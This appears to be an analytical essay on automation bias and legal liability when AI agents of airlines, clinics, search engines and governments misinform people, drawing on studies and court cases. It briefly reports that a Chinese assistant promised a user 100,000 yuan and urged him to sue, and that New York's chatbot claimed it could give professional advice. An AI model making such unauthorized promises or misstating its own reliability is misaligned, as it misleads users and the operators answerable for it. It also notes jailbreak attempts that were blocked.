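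*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found some evidence that automation bias is much weaker when experts carry out their own real tasks, though few studies have looked at this. Most experiments with AI systems that explain their advice recruit non-experts, many of them crowd workers who earn money by finishing quickly and have no stake in the decision. According to the survey, people with no stake put in less effort.

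The survey also found that experts in a field asked how a system had reached a prediction before they would trust it, because they knew that the choice of method can change a result or that their decision would affect someone else. Lay participants asked for evidence for a recommendation but took less interest in the method. When they were just looking something up, they didn't ask about sources either.

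Qazi and colleagues used written cases with no real patients, so their doctors may have been less careful than they would be on a ward. But a ward also has interruptions, and Goddard and colleagues list workload and time pressure among the conditions that affect automation bias. Across the studies pooled in their review, wrong advice from clinical systems raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. If doctors got 20 decisions in 100 wrong without the system, wrong advice would raise that to about 25.

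None of these studies involved call centres, and it isn't obvious whether call-centre employees would catch more or fewer wrong answers than the participants did. They have far less training than radiologists, but comparing an answer with a membership record is far easier than reading a mammogram. A catch rate of 70% looks optimistic for an employee with a queue of callers. The most experienced radiologists rated about 45% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion they were given was wrong. If call-centre employees catch 45% of wrong answers, the app's agent needs an error rate of about 1.2%, instead of the 0.67% in the original calculation, to protect each passenger as well as the call centre does. Moving the agent into the app still reduces passengers' protection, but by less than in the original calculation.

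### Members of the public with a medical chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues tested 1,298 adults in the UK in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

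The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) and could ask it as many questions as they liked. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people meant an internet search or what they already knew. Participants then chose a course of action and listed the conditions they had considered. Each did at most two scenarios, and the researchers collected 600 responses from each group.

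When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models identified at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of identifying a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which would put the control group at a little under half.

The results for what to do were closer together. The models alone chose the best course of action 56.3% of the time. People using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group, so the experiment detected no effect from the chatbots. Every group tended to underestimate how serious the situation was. These results matter more for safety, because a patient who makes that mistake may stay at home when they should be in hospital.

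Bean and colleagues then searched the conversations to find out where the relevant conditions had got lost.

| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

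The models did worse in conversation partly because people left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts closely, and in 16 the participant's opening message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Doctors are trained to ask about such details because patients often don't know which symptoms matter.

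The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. Neither could have known that a slightly different message would have produced the opposite advice.

More than half of the total loss, however, occurred when people left out a relevant condition that the model had mentioned. The models mentioned at least one in roughly 69% of conversations on average, but people included one in barely half as many final answers.

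Participants kept and discarded the chatbot's suggestions almost at random rather than rejecting them all, so this wasn't simply the reverse of over-reliance. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. Random picks from the chatbot's suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so the participants' own judgement improved accuracy by less than five percentage points.

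Bean and colleagues found signs of misplaced trust. Two participants explained their choices as if the model were a person, one of them writing that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Some participants did check the model well. One held back a symptom and used it later to test the model's suggestions, and others steered the conversation away from a mistake. But the main failure was in communication. The models often didn't get the facts they needed, and the participants often couldn't tell which part of the reply to keep.

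The 94.9% figure somewhat overstates the models' performance, because a model got credit for naming one relevant condition even if the rest of its list was wrong. In real use, a patient has to act on the list, and one right entry among several wrong ones helps only a reader who can pick it out. A physician may be more able to do that than a patient.

Low effort could explain some of the poor results, but it alone can't explain why participants with chatbots did worse than the control group at naming conditions. Participants earned £2.25 each for imagining symptoms, and someone with a real headache would probably describe it more fully. But the control group earned the same amount for imagining the same symptoms.

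The age of the models is a bigger limitation. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and models have improved a great deal since. A current model may well ask more follow-up questions, which would recover some of the facts that participants left out. It may also offer fewer wrong suggestions for the user to sort through. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but were unsure whether users would benefit. They had found that a model's scores on medical exam questions were largely unrelated to how well people did when using it.

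They also replaced the human participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did with the same chatbots. The simulated patients were presumably better at describing the scenario and understanding the reply, which again suggests that the problems arose in the exchange between person and model.

Part of this exchange should be easier for the refund agent, because it can read the booking and the membership record and doesn't need the passenger to mention silver status. It still depends on the passenger for facts that aren't in the booking, such as what a member of staff promised at the gate. If the agent's reply lists three possible entitlements with conditions, the passenger also has to work out which one applies, much as Bean's participants had to choose among diagnoses.

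*People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, *NEJM AI*, 2025) reports the more familiar problem of people believing bad advice, whereas Bean found that people discarded good advice. The findings are compatible if lay people can't tell good advice from bad. Telling the public to be more sceptical would then reduce how much bad advice they believe but increase how much good advice they discard, as it did for the employee who rejected one answer in ten at random.

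### What employees have besides scepticism

Both the physicians and the public followed wrong advice and failed to use correct advice. The experiments used different tasks, so they don't provide a single measure of how much worse the public does. They suggest that an employee's advantage over a passenger comes from knowledge and the conditions of the job, and has little to do with attitude. The evidence is stronger for some of these factors than for others.

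The evidence is strongest for knowledge. Experience more than doubled the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly after a wrong suggestion, and made pathologists less dependent on the AI. A user's knowledge also changes how a designer can help. Goddard and colleagues found that a system causes less automation bias when it provides information instead of a recommendation. The agent could show the employee the passenger's status and the compensation rule without stating a conclusion. A passenger might also find this useful if the rule is short and clear, but many would just want to know what the airline owes them.

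Feedback should help an employee learn where the agent tends to go wrong. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites research from 2019 in which human-AI teams performed better once the people understood the system's strengths and weaknesses, even though the system was no more accurate. An employee who uses the refund agent 50 times a day can build up this understanding, but a passenger who flies twice a year can't. Bean and colleagues add that models' behaviour is hard for anyone to predict because it is sensitive to small changes in wording.

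Employees learn only from errors they hear about, so they get the least practice at catching the errors that passengers are least able to notice. A passenger who was never told about a voucher won't call back about it, so an employee could pass on that error for years and become more confident in the agent each time.

According to *Check the box!*, people in flight simulations showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also lists accountability, along with the task and the design of the interface, among the factors that affect how strong the bias is.

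Whether staff check an agent's answer depends on what their employer measures. An employee who is held responsible for wrong refunds has a reason to open the membership record, while one whose bonus depends on short calls has a reason to skip it. The passenger has more at stake than either employee because the $400 is theirs, but they have nothing to check the answer against.

Colleagues help less than we might expect when they make a decision together. In another of the flight simulations that *Check the box!* describes, crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone, and Parasuraman and Manzey also found the bias in teams. Two employees who see the same confident answer may both assume that it is right, or that the other has checked it. Colleagues are more useful when an employee can ask them afterwards, or when one of them notices an odd answer and reports it. Passengers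 have no such colleagues unless they happen to share a forum, as Cursor's programmers did.

An airline can take most of these advantages away from its staff without changing the agent, by replacing experienced employees with temporary ones, shortening calls, and never telling staff which refunds were wrong. An employee would still take the call, and the agent would still count as internal, but passengers who phone would have little more protection than those who use the app.

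## Who pays when a company's agent misinforms someone

A passenger who acts on a wrong answer from an airline's agent loses the money first. The airline bears the loss only if the passenger notices the error and persuades the airline to pay or a court to order it to. Courts have ruled on few such disputes, mostly over small sums. Much of the argument has been over whether the person who got the answer should have checked it.

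### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Lawyers usually start with the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia. In November 2022, on the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. Moffatt asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could use a refund form to apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But its answer linked to a policy page on the same site, which said passengers could not apply after completing their trip.

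Moffatt bought a full-fare ticket to Toronto and, five days later, a full-fare ticket back. The next day Moffatt applied for the refund, and Air Canada refused. When Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chat, a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out that it had linked to the right page.

The tribunal treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation. To win such a claim, a person has to prove five things:

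1. The company owed them a duty of care.
2. What it told them was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
3. The company was negligent in telling them.
4. They reasonably relied on it.
5. They lost something by relying on it.

The first two were easy to settle because a company owes its customers reasonable care over what it tells them, and Air Canada had already admitted that the answer was misleading.

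Air Canada's main defence was that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot.

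The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. Rivers replied that Air Canada had not explained why the linked page was "inherently more trustworthy" than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. Moffatt had no reason to know which part was accurate, so relying on the chatbot was reasonable.

The damages were meant to put Moffatt in the position they would have been in without the wrong answer. An airline employee had told Moffatt by phone that the reduced fare was about $380 each way (all sums in this case are in Canadian dollars). With taxes and charges, the tribunal calculated, the two flights should have cost $979.48. It put the amount Moffatt had paid at $1,630.36, so the damages were:

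$1,630.36 − $979.48 = $650.88

Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02. The tribunal made two $10 addition errors, both in the airline's favour. The ticket prices it lists add up to $1,640.36, and the reduced fares with taxes and charges add up to $969.48. With the correct sums, the damages would have been $670.88, which is $20 more than the tribunal awarded.

### How much the decision settles

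*Moffatt* is more famous than its legal weight justifies. It is a small-claims ruling that other courts do not have to follow. Rivers decided it on written submissions, Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. Even so, *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* (Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, October 2026) used it as a guide to how South African courts might rule, because no reported case there had dealt with a chatbot.

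Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. Moffatt used it a few weeks before ChatGPT's release, so it may have followed a script instead of generating its own text. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, regrets that the decision gives so little information about why the airline was negligent. Negligence should depend on how much care a company took, and the tribunal had little evidence beyond the wrong answer and the airline's failure to explain it. An airline that had tested its chatbot against its fare rules every week might have had a defence.

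The decision also leaves open whether a company can protect itself by contract. Air Canada claimed that its tariff, the terms on which it carries passengers, excluded liability. But it did not produce the relevant terms, so Rivers held that it had not proved the defence.

The idea that companies are responsible for what their machines do is much older than chatbots. Sookman cites a US case in which an insurer had to honour a policy renewal that its computer had issued. The court reasoned that a computer operates only on the information and directions its programmers supply. This reasoning is harder to apply to a language model, because nobody at the company wrote the answer or decided that the model should give it.

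### The clinic's chatbot

A German court addressed this difficulty in May 2026. Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company, had a chatbot on its website that answered questions and offered appointments. In April 2025 the chatbot answered that the company's two managing directors, doctors who appear in public as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick", were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Neither had completed specialist training, and two other specialist titles it gave them do not exist. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, sued the company in the Higher Regional Court of Hamm.

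Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, so no human decided what it answered. It said an outside firm had built the system using only the clinic's texts, which did not contain the error. It also argued that the public knows AI makes mistakes and would look at the doctors' profiles on the website, which were correct.

The court granted the association's claim in full. It treated the chatbot as a technical means the company used to communicate with patients, and found that the company had enough control over it. After the association complained, Aesthetify had switched the chatbot off, instructed it to answer neutrally when asked about specialists, and added a filter to block the German word for specialist. The false answers stopped, which the court took as proof of control.

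This evidence of control is weaker than it looks, because it is much easier for a company to block a known error than to predict one. But a clinic can predict that patients will ask about its doctors' qualifications and can check the answers against its staff records, and an airline can predict questions about refunds.

The association did not need to find a patient who had believed the chatbot or lost money, because German unfair-competition law prohibits misleading commercial statements likely to lead consumers to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The association recovered only €260 in costs, but the court ordered the company to stop, with fines of up to €250,000 for each culpable violation. A consumer body that can sue like this can act on errors that individual customers don't notice. It would still need to find the errors, and an error about a doctor's qualifications is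 easier to find than one about a voucher that depends on a passenger's membership record.

The ruling was not final as of June 2026, and the Hamm court had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that no US court appeared to have decided a similar case by June 2026. California's AB 316, passed in 2025, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The company can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm or that someone else was partly at fault, so it might blame a customer for failing to check the agent's answer.

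### Answers about other people's business

Air Canada's and Aesthetify's chatbots misinformed customers about the companies themselves. General-purpose assistants and search engines mostly answer questions about other people, and courts have disagreed more about who is responsible for those answers.

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the person who received the false answer was unusually well placed to check it. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a US gun-rights group. ChatGPT replied that it could not open the link he had given it. After he tried repeatedly, it produced a summary containing an invented accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled the group's money. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C*, Riehl already had a copy of the real complaint and had seen ChatGPT make things up before. Within about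 an hour and a half, he knew that the accusation was false.

Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled against him on three grounds. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, given Riehl's experience and the repeated warnings. Second, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent, and as a public figure he had to prove more than negligence. The court refused to treat releasing a fallible model as negligent in itself, because OpenAI would then be liable for every error, however much care it took. Third, Walters admitted that he had suffered no damage.

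In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the law professor Eric Goldman says he thinks the claim was so weak that the ruling offers only limited guidance. He points out that if disclaimers alone can defeat a defamation claim, nobody will win such a claim over an AI model's output. He also notes that the court judged OpenAI's care by industry practice, which OpenAI largely sets. A year later, an article on the media-law blog Inforrm questioned whether disclaimers would remain as effective as people come to trust AI more.

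OpenAI's warnings could protect Walters, the subject of the false story, only if readers heeded them, as Riehl did. If another reader had ignored them and believed the story, the warnings would not have protected Walters's reputation, but OpenAI could still have cited them in its defence.

In a Chinese case, a user asked a general-purpose assistant about a university, and its answer included a campus that did not exist. The assistant kept repeating the claim after he challenged it. According to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*, when he presented evidence, its reply promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued for 9,999 yuan.

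The court dismissed the claim. It had announced by 29 December 2025 that the ruling was final, though some reports date the ruling to January 2026. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) reports that the promise of compensation did not bind the provider, because an AI system cannot form a legal intention of its own under Chinese law and the provider had not used the assistant to make such an offer. The court also held that the user could not reasonably rely on the promise.

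The user's claim over the false information failed too, because the court required him to prove fault and harm. The provider had put warnings on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat interface, and had used standard industry methods to improve accuracy. The invented campus had not affected his later decisions. The court added that providers must do more when their services cover fields such as healthcare or psychological counselling.

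In May 2026 a Munich court took a much stricter view of AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. When someone typed the name of a German publisher's online shop into Google, the search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". The overview for that search began with "Yes" and described dubious business practices. It had confused the publisher and a related company with unconnected firms. None of the linked pages supported the connection, and the first source it cited did not mention either company.

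Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected this argument (LG München I (2026)), using a principle from German press law. A newspaper is responsible for a self-contained statement on its front page even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the front page. The court held that an AI overview is self-contained in the same way. These overviews contained no hint that they might be unreliable, so users generally had no reason to check them. The court added that the overview would lose much of its usefulness if everyone had to check every link.

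The Munich court granted a preliminary injunction, not damages. It did not need to decide whether Google's duty to check arises only after a complaint, because the publishers had complained in February. Google says it plans to appeal and calls the errors "specific and narrow", according to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview*.

### Why the outcomes differ

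| Case | Subject of the false answer | What the recipient could check | Warnings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt*, 2024 | The airline's own refund rule | A linked page that contradicted the answer | The decision mentions none | $650.88 in damages |
| *Walters*, 2025 | A radio host | The real complaint, which the journalist already had | Repeated warnings | Claim dismissed |
| Hangzhou, 2025 | A university, and a promise to pay | The user found evidence that disproved the answer | Warnings in several places | Claim dismissed |
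| Hamm, May 2026 | The clinic's own doctors | The doctors' profiles on the same website | The clinic relied on public awareness that AI errs | Order to stop |
| Munich, May 2026 | Two publishers | Linked pages, none of which supported the answer | None in the overview's text | Preliminary order to stop |

Differences between legal systems explain part of this, but courts in the same country have also disagreed. On 1 June 2026, four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court declined to treat AI search summaries as the search engine operator's own commercial statements. It reasoned that users understand them as summaries of other people's websites, according to *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) by the law firm Grünecker. The firm considers the Berlin approach closer to how AI search works.

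The type of claim matters too. Moffatt wanted money and had to prove reliance and loss, while the German claimants wanted the false statements to stop. The Berlin claims concerned trademarks and unfair competition, and the Munich publishers were defending their reputation. The publishers did not need to prove that Google was at fault, and the Hamm association did not need to prove that anyone had been harmed. Walters and the Hangzhou user would probably have lost even without the warnings, because neither could show any damage.

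The two providers that had repeatedly displayed warnings both won. But they also ran general-purpose assistants and faced claimants who had suffered no loss, so the cases can't show how much the warnings contributed.

Aesthetify lost although it argued that the public knows AI makes mistakes. *Moffatt* leaves it unclear whether an explicit warning from an airline would work better. Air Canada lost even though its chatbot had linked directly to the correct policy, which is more useful than a general statement that AI can make mistakes. But Rivers found the reliance reasonable because Moffatt had no reason to think one part of the site more accurate than another, and a notice that the policy page overrides the chatbot would have given Moffatt a reason. Delta tells passengers not to rely on its Concierge at all, which would test the point more directly. One reply, suggested by the Munich court's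 remark about usefulness, is that an airline can hardly invite passengers to use an assistant for their refunds and then blame them for believing it.

For customer-service agents, I would expect the subject of the answer to matter most.

The rulings may differ because some companies could check their AI's answers more easily than others. Air Canada and Aesthetify each had the correct information and could easily have compared it with their chatbot's answers. The Hangzhou court stressed that the provider of a general-purpose assistant gets a mass of unpredictable questions in every field and cannot review all the answers. The two unfair-competition rulings in Germany fit this explanation. A court in Hamm held a clinic responsible for what its chatbot told visitors about the clinic, while a court in Berlin did not hold a search engine operator responsible for summaries of other people's sites.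 The Munich ruling fits less well, though the court pointed out that Google could have compared its overview with the pages it cited.

### Reasonable reliance and the ability to check

Reasonable reliance is the legal test of whether a person was justified in acting on a statement without checking it. The test largely overlaps with whether the person could check the answer in practice, which depends on knowledge, records, time and a reason to doubt. Riehl had all four, while Moffatt had time and a link but no reason to doubt the chatbot. A passenger whose airline wrongly tells them they get only their fare back has a stronger case for reliance than Moffatt did, because they have no access to the record that would show the error.

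The test is what a person should have checked, which may be less than they could have checked. Moffatt had hundreds of dollars at stake and could have opened the linked page in a minute. A careful customer might have done so, noticed the contradiction and asked an employee about it. But if the law required everyone to open the page, the 500,000 passengers in the earlier example would spend more than 8,000 hours doing so. The airline could find the same error by comparing the chatbot's answer with its own policy once.

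Customers may also be able to argue that the chatbot's promise binds the company as a contract. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a representative who had no permission to make a deal can still bind the company if the company's conduct led a reasonable customer to believe the representative had permission. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* argues that a customer-service chatbot fits this description because it carries the company's brand and has an official role. Someone who tricks a chatbot into an absurd offer would have a much weaker case. The Hangzhou user would too, since few people would expect a general-purpose assistant to have authority to pay 100,000 yuan.

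Both routes help customers mainly when the agent promises too much. Moffatt discovered the error because Air Canada refused to pay the refund that its chatbot had described. If a chatbot wrongly tells a passenger that no voucher is due, the passenger makes no claim and so has no refusal to take to a tribunal. An airline that worries mostly about lawsuits therefore has a reason to make its agent say no when in doubt, which would leave more passengers without money they are owed.

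### When an employee repeats the agent's error

Suppose Air Canada had given the chatbot only to its call-centre staff. The chatbot tells an employee that passengers can apply for a bereavement fare after they travel, the employee repeats this to Moffatt, and Moffatt books at full fare.

Moffatt's claim would be much the same if an employee answering the airline's phone line had given the wrong information. The airline would owe the same duty of care, and the false statement and the loss would be the same. Relying on that employee would be at least as reasonable as relying on the chatbot. In the real case, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its human "servants" and "representatives" or from its chatbot, and Rivers noted that the airline had not explained why.

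Only the negligence element might change. The airline could argue that it took reasonable care by having a trained employee review the agent's advice. That argument would be stronger if the employee had the policy open and time to read it, and weaker if the airline had told staff to read the agent's answers aloud and keep calls short.

Keeping the agent internal therefore makes harm less likely but does little to change the legal rule. In the earlier illustration, staff missed 60 errors in 10,000 conversations, while passengers using the app missed 180. A passenger harmed by one of these errors has broadly the same claim in either case.

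A passenger misinformed by phone may find the claim harder to prove than one misinformed by a chatbot. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Moffatt also phoned Air Canada on the day of the first booking to ask about the size of the discount, but the tribunal had no evidence that the employee said anything about applying after the trip. If that employee had made the false statement, Moffatt might have had only a memory of the call as evidence against the airline's denial. An app that lets customers keep a transcript gives them better evidence than most phone calls do.

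The call also shows how easily an employee can miss a chance to prevent a loss. The employee knew that Moffatt wanted a bereavement fare. If the employee had asked whether Moffatt had applied for it yet, the two might have discovered the error before either flight.

### Errors that stay inside the firm

Many errors made by an internal agent never reach a customer. An engineer may waste an afternoon on bad advice, or an employee may refund the same booking twice. The firm usually pays for these errors, in wages or cash. It also keeps the money it saves by skipping checks, so it has good reason to weigh those savings against the cost of the errors. Outsiders therefore have less reason to tell it how much checking to do.

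The firm's incentives are worse when the customer bears the loss. Air Canada charged Moffatt $1,376 for the two flights before taxes and charges, compared with $760 at the reduced rate, so it took in $616 more than it would have at that rate. It later had to pay $812.02. Suppose an airline made the same error with many passengers, and a share q of them won the same award. Its average gain per passenger would be:

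$616 − q × $812.02

The airline would lose money only if more than about 76% of the misinformed passengers won their claims. If one in ten won, about the share who formally appealed in the insurance survey, the airline would gain an average of about $535 per misinformed passenger. This leaves out staff time, bad publicity and passengers who would not have flown at full fare. Nothing suggests that Air Canada misled anyone on purpose. But damages that only cover one customer's loss give a company little financial reason to look for errors that most customers never pursue. An order like the one in Hamm, with large fines for repeating the statement, gives a company more reason to look for them.

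Some internal errors, though, harm employees rather than the firm. When a human-resources agent wrongly denies a leave request, the employee bears the loss, and the firm has as little financial reason to look for the error as the airline does.

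## Citizens who rely on a government's agent

Someone who gets a wrong answer from a tax office or an immigration service cannot switch to another government, whereas a passenger misinformed by an airline can sue it and book with a competitor next time. Government answers also concern what the law requires of people or what the state owes them, so acting on a wrong one can lead to a penalty, a lost benefit or trouble with immigration status. Citizens often bear the loss under US law, even when nobody disputes that the official advice was wrong.

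### Richmond's annuity

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), in which a human official gave the wrong advice. Charles Richmond, a welder for the Navy, retired in 1981 because of poor eyesight and received a disability annuity. Under the rules at the time, he would lose it if he earned at least 80% of his old job's current pay in each of two consecutive years. In 1982 Congress changed the law so that one such year was enough.

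In 1986 Richmond, a part-time school bus driver, had the chance to work overtime. He asked a Navy personnel specialist how much he could earn. The specialist explained the old two-year rule and gave him an official form that also described it. Richmond earned $19,936 that year, which put him over the limit, and he lost six months of payments worth $3,993.

An appeals court ordered the government to pay Richmond under the doctrine of estoppel, which stops someone from going back on a statement that another person has relied on. The Supreme Court reversed the order because the US Constitution lets money leave the Treasury only as a statute provides, and the statute denied him these payments. The Court reasoned that if wrong advice could override a statute, officials who disliked a limit on benefits could cancel it by telling people it did not apply to them.

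Justice Stevens agreed that Richmond should lose but rejected this reasoning. He argued that Congress had already set aside money for pensions, so the dispute was only about the rules for paying it out. The Court left open whether estoppel could ever succeed in a case that did not involve public money, though it noted that it had reversed every finding of estoppel against the government that it had reviewed.

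Richmond also could not sue for negligent misrepresentation, as Moffatt did against Air Canada, because the statute that allows people to sue the US government for wrongs by its employees excludes misrepresentation claims. Government staff have no more protection than the public when the advice concerns their own benefits. OPM, the agency that Richmond sued, has cited the ruling against Richmond in refusing a federal employee's claim over annual leave.

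Richmond may not have lost money overall. He earned about $7,400 more in 1986 than he had averaged over the previous four years, though he had to work for it. Damages like Moffatt's, which put a person where they would have been without the wrong answer, might have given him very little. The rule is harsher on people who give up a benefit because of bad advice and get nothing in exchange.

### Legitimate expectations in England and the EU

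English law gives citizens somewhat more protection. Under the doctrine of legitimate expectation, a court can hold a public body to a promise if breaking it would be so unfair as to amount to an abuse of power. In *Coughlan* (1999), the Court of Appeal ruled against a health authority that wanted to close a home after promising a severely disabled woman that she could live there for life.

Courts set demanding conditions for relying on an official answer. In *MFK Underwriting*, a tax case reported in 1990, the court held that taxpayers can rely on the tax authority's answer only if they disclosed all the relevant facts and the answer was clear and unqualified. EU courts look for precise, unconditional and consistent assurances from an authorised source, and they do not protect an expectation that contradicts a clear rule of EU law. English courts are also reluctant to enforce a promise that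 a public body had no power to make.

Richmond would therefore have struggled in England too, because he wanted payments that a statute denied him. The difference from US law matters more when the authority could lawfully have kept its word. Even then, a chatbot's answer would probably fail the test, because few people disclose all the relevant facts in a two-line question, and any general warning to double-check the chatbot's answers qualifies all of them.

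### How official tools simplify the law

The US tax authority, the IRS, has already moved a tool from its call centre to the public, as the airline in the refund example might. According to *Automated Agencies* (Blank and Osofsky, 2023), the IRS gave its telephone staff a program in 2008 that supplied questions to ask the caller and then an answer to read out. Staff who worked from printed publications had been giving callers conflicting answers, and the IRS concluded that the program made them faster, more accurate and more consistent. Two years later it put a version called the Interactive Tax Assistant on its website, where it had more than five million visits in 2020. Staff had been reading the answers out, so the public probably lost less protection by using the tool directly than if staff had been checking them. But an employee might at least have noticed that a caller had misunderstood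 a question.

Blank and Osofsky, two law professors, studied such tools across the US federal government. They use the word "simplexity" for official explanations that make complicated law sound simple. Some simplifications favour the user. In one of their examples, a car salesman asks the tax tool whether he can deduct the cost of a business degree, and after a few yes-or-no questions it answers that he can. But the IRS has often challenged such deductions, and courts have ruled both ways. If the IRS audits him, the tool's answer does not bind the agency. Nor can he use the answer to show that he had a "reasonable basis" for the deduction, a defence against certain penalties, because the tool is not on the list of sources that count for this purpose.

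Other simplifications cost the user money. The parents of a student with a swimming scholarship tell the tool that the scholarship was payment for services, since she has to compete, and it answers that the money is taxable. But a 1977 IRS ruling treats many athletic scholarships as tax-free, so the parents may pay tax they don't owe. No audit will correct the mistake, because the government has no reason to challenge someone who pays too much.

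An answer can also be accurate but too narrow. Emma, a chatbot on the US immigration service's website, answered a question about leaving the country for eight months by saying that trips of less than a year usually don't affect permanent residence. But an absence of more than six months can interrupt the continuous residence required for citizenship. That warning was on another page, several clicks away. A lawyer would probably have asked whether the traveller hoped to become a citizen.

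The tools selected these answers from text that people had written in advance, as Lawsky explains in *The Automated Legal Guidance Effect*, so none of them was a hallucination. An agent that writes its own answers from the same guidance can repeat these simplifications and add new errors.

In 2021, Blank and Osofsky interviewed officials responsible for the tools and found little concern about any of this. One official said that "none of the content itself could ever be inaccurate", since the agency had approved all of it. Some thought that people did not rely on the tools, because the tools only provided information. Agencies mostly evaluated whether users found the tools easy to use, and none published an archive of past answers. People who can't afford a lawyer are the most exposed.

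### New York City's chatbot for businesses

New York City launched its MyCity AI chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners with city rules, and promised "trusted information" from more than 2,000 city web pages. Journalists tested it the following March. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), it answered that employers could take a share of their workers' tips, that shops could refuse cash, and that landlords could reject tenants who pay with housing vouchers. All three are illegal in New York, although landlords can reject vouchers in rare circumstances.

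A business owner who followed these answers would have risked a penalty, but much of the harm would have fallen on workers and tenants. They had never used the chatbot, so a disclaimer on its web page could not have warned them.

The city kept the chatbot online and strengthened the page's warnings, telling visitors to double-check the chatbot's answers and not to use them as legal or professional advice. When The Markup's reporters asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it answered yes. The city later improved some answers and seems to have limited which questions the chatbot would answer.

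An audit by the New York City Comptroller (2025) found that the chatbot still did not provide consistently accurate or reliable information. The city's technology office rejected all the audit's recommendations, which covered the whole MyCity project. In January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and named it as a possible saving. By 4 February the city had taken it down, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). That was 22 months after the errors became public, and the mayor who launched the chatbot had already left office. An airline with such an agent would have risked losing customers to a rival.

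Outsiders can check a government agent's answers about general rules more easily than an airline's answers about a passenger's membership status. City law is public, so reporters and a tenants' lawyer could test the chatbot without access to internal records. This makes independent testing a realistic safeguard, though it doesn't help the shopkeeper who asks one question.

### GOV.UK Chat

The UK government tested its chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, for much longer before a full launch. The Government Digital Service, which builds the chatbot, released it in the government's mobile app in May 2026. It runs on Anthropic's Claude models and answers only from guidance on GOV.UK, the government's website. In two pilots, more than 10,000 people asked it roughly 26,000 questions.

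According to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the chatbot's accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%. Assessors rated an answer as accurate only if it met every standard for published guidance, and many of the answers that failed still addressed part of the question. The chatbot answered 88% of the questions within its scope. Its guardrails stopped all 508 attempts by users to trick it into producing something inappropriate.

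GOV.UK Chat links each answer to the pages it draws on and can ask a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous. Automated monitoring flags possible problems for people to review, according to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). The developers chose accuracy over speed, so answers took 10.7 seconds on average. The main gap during the pilots was that the chatbot could not connect users to a human adviser, although some wanted to speak to one who could see their records.

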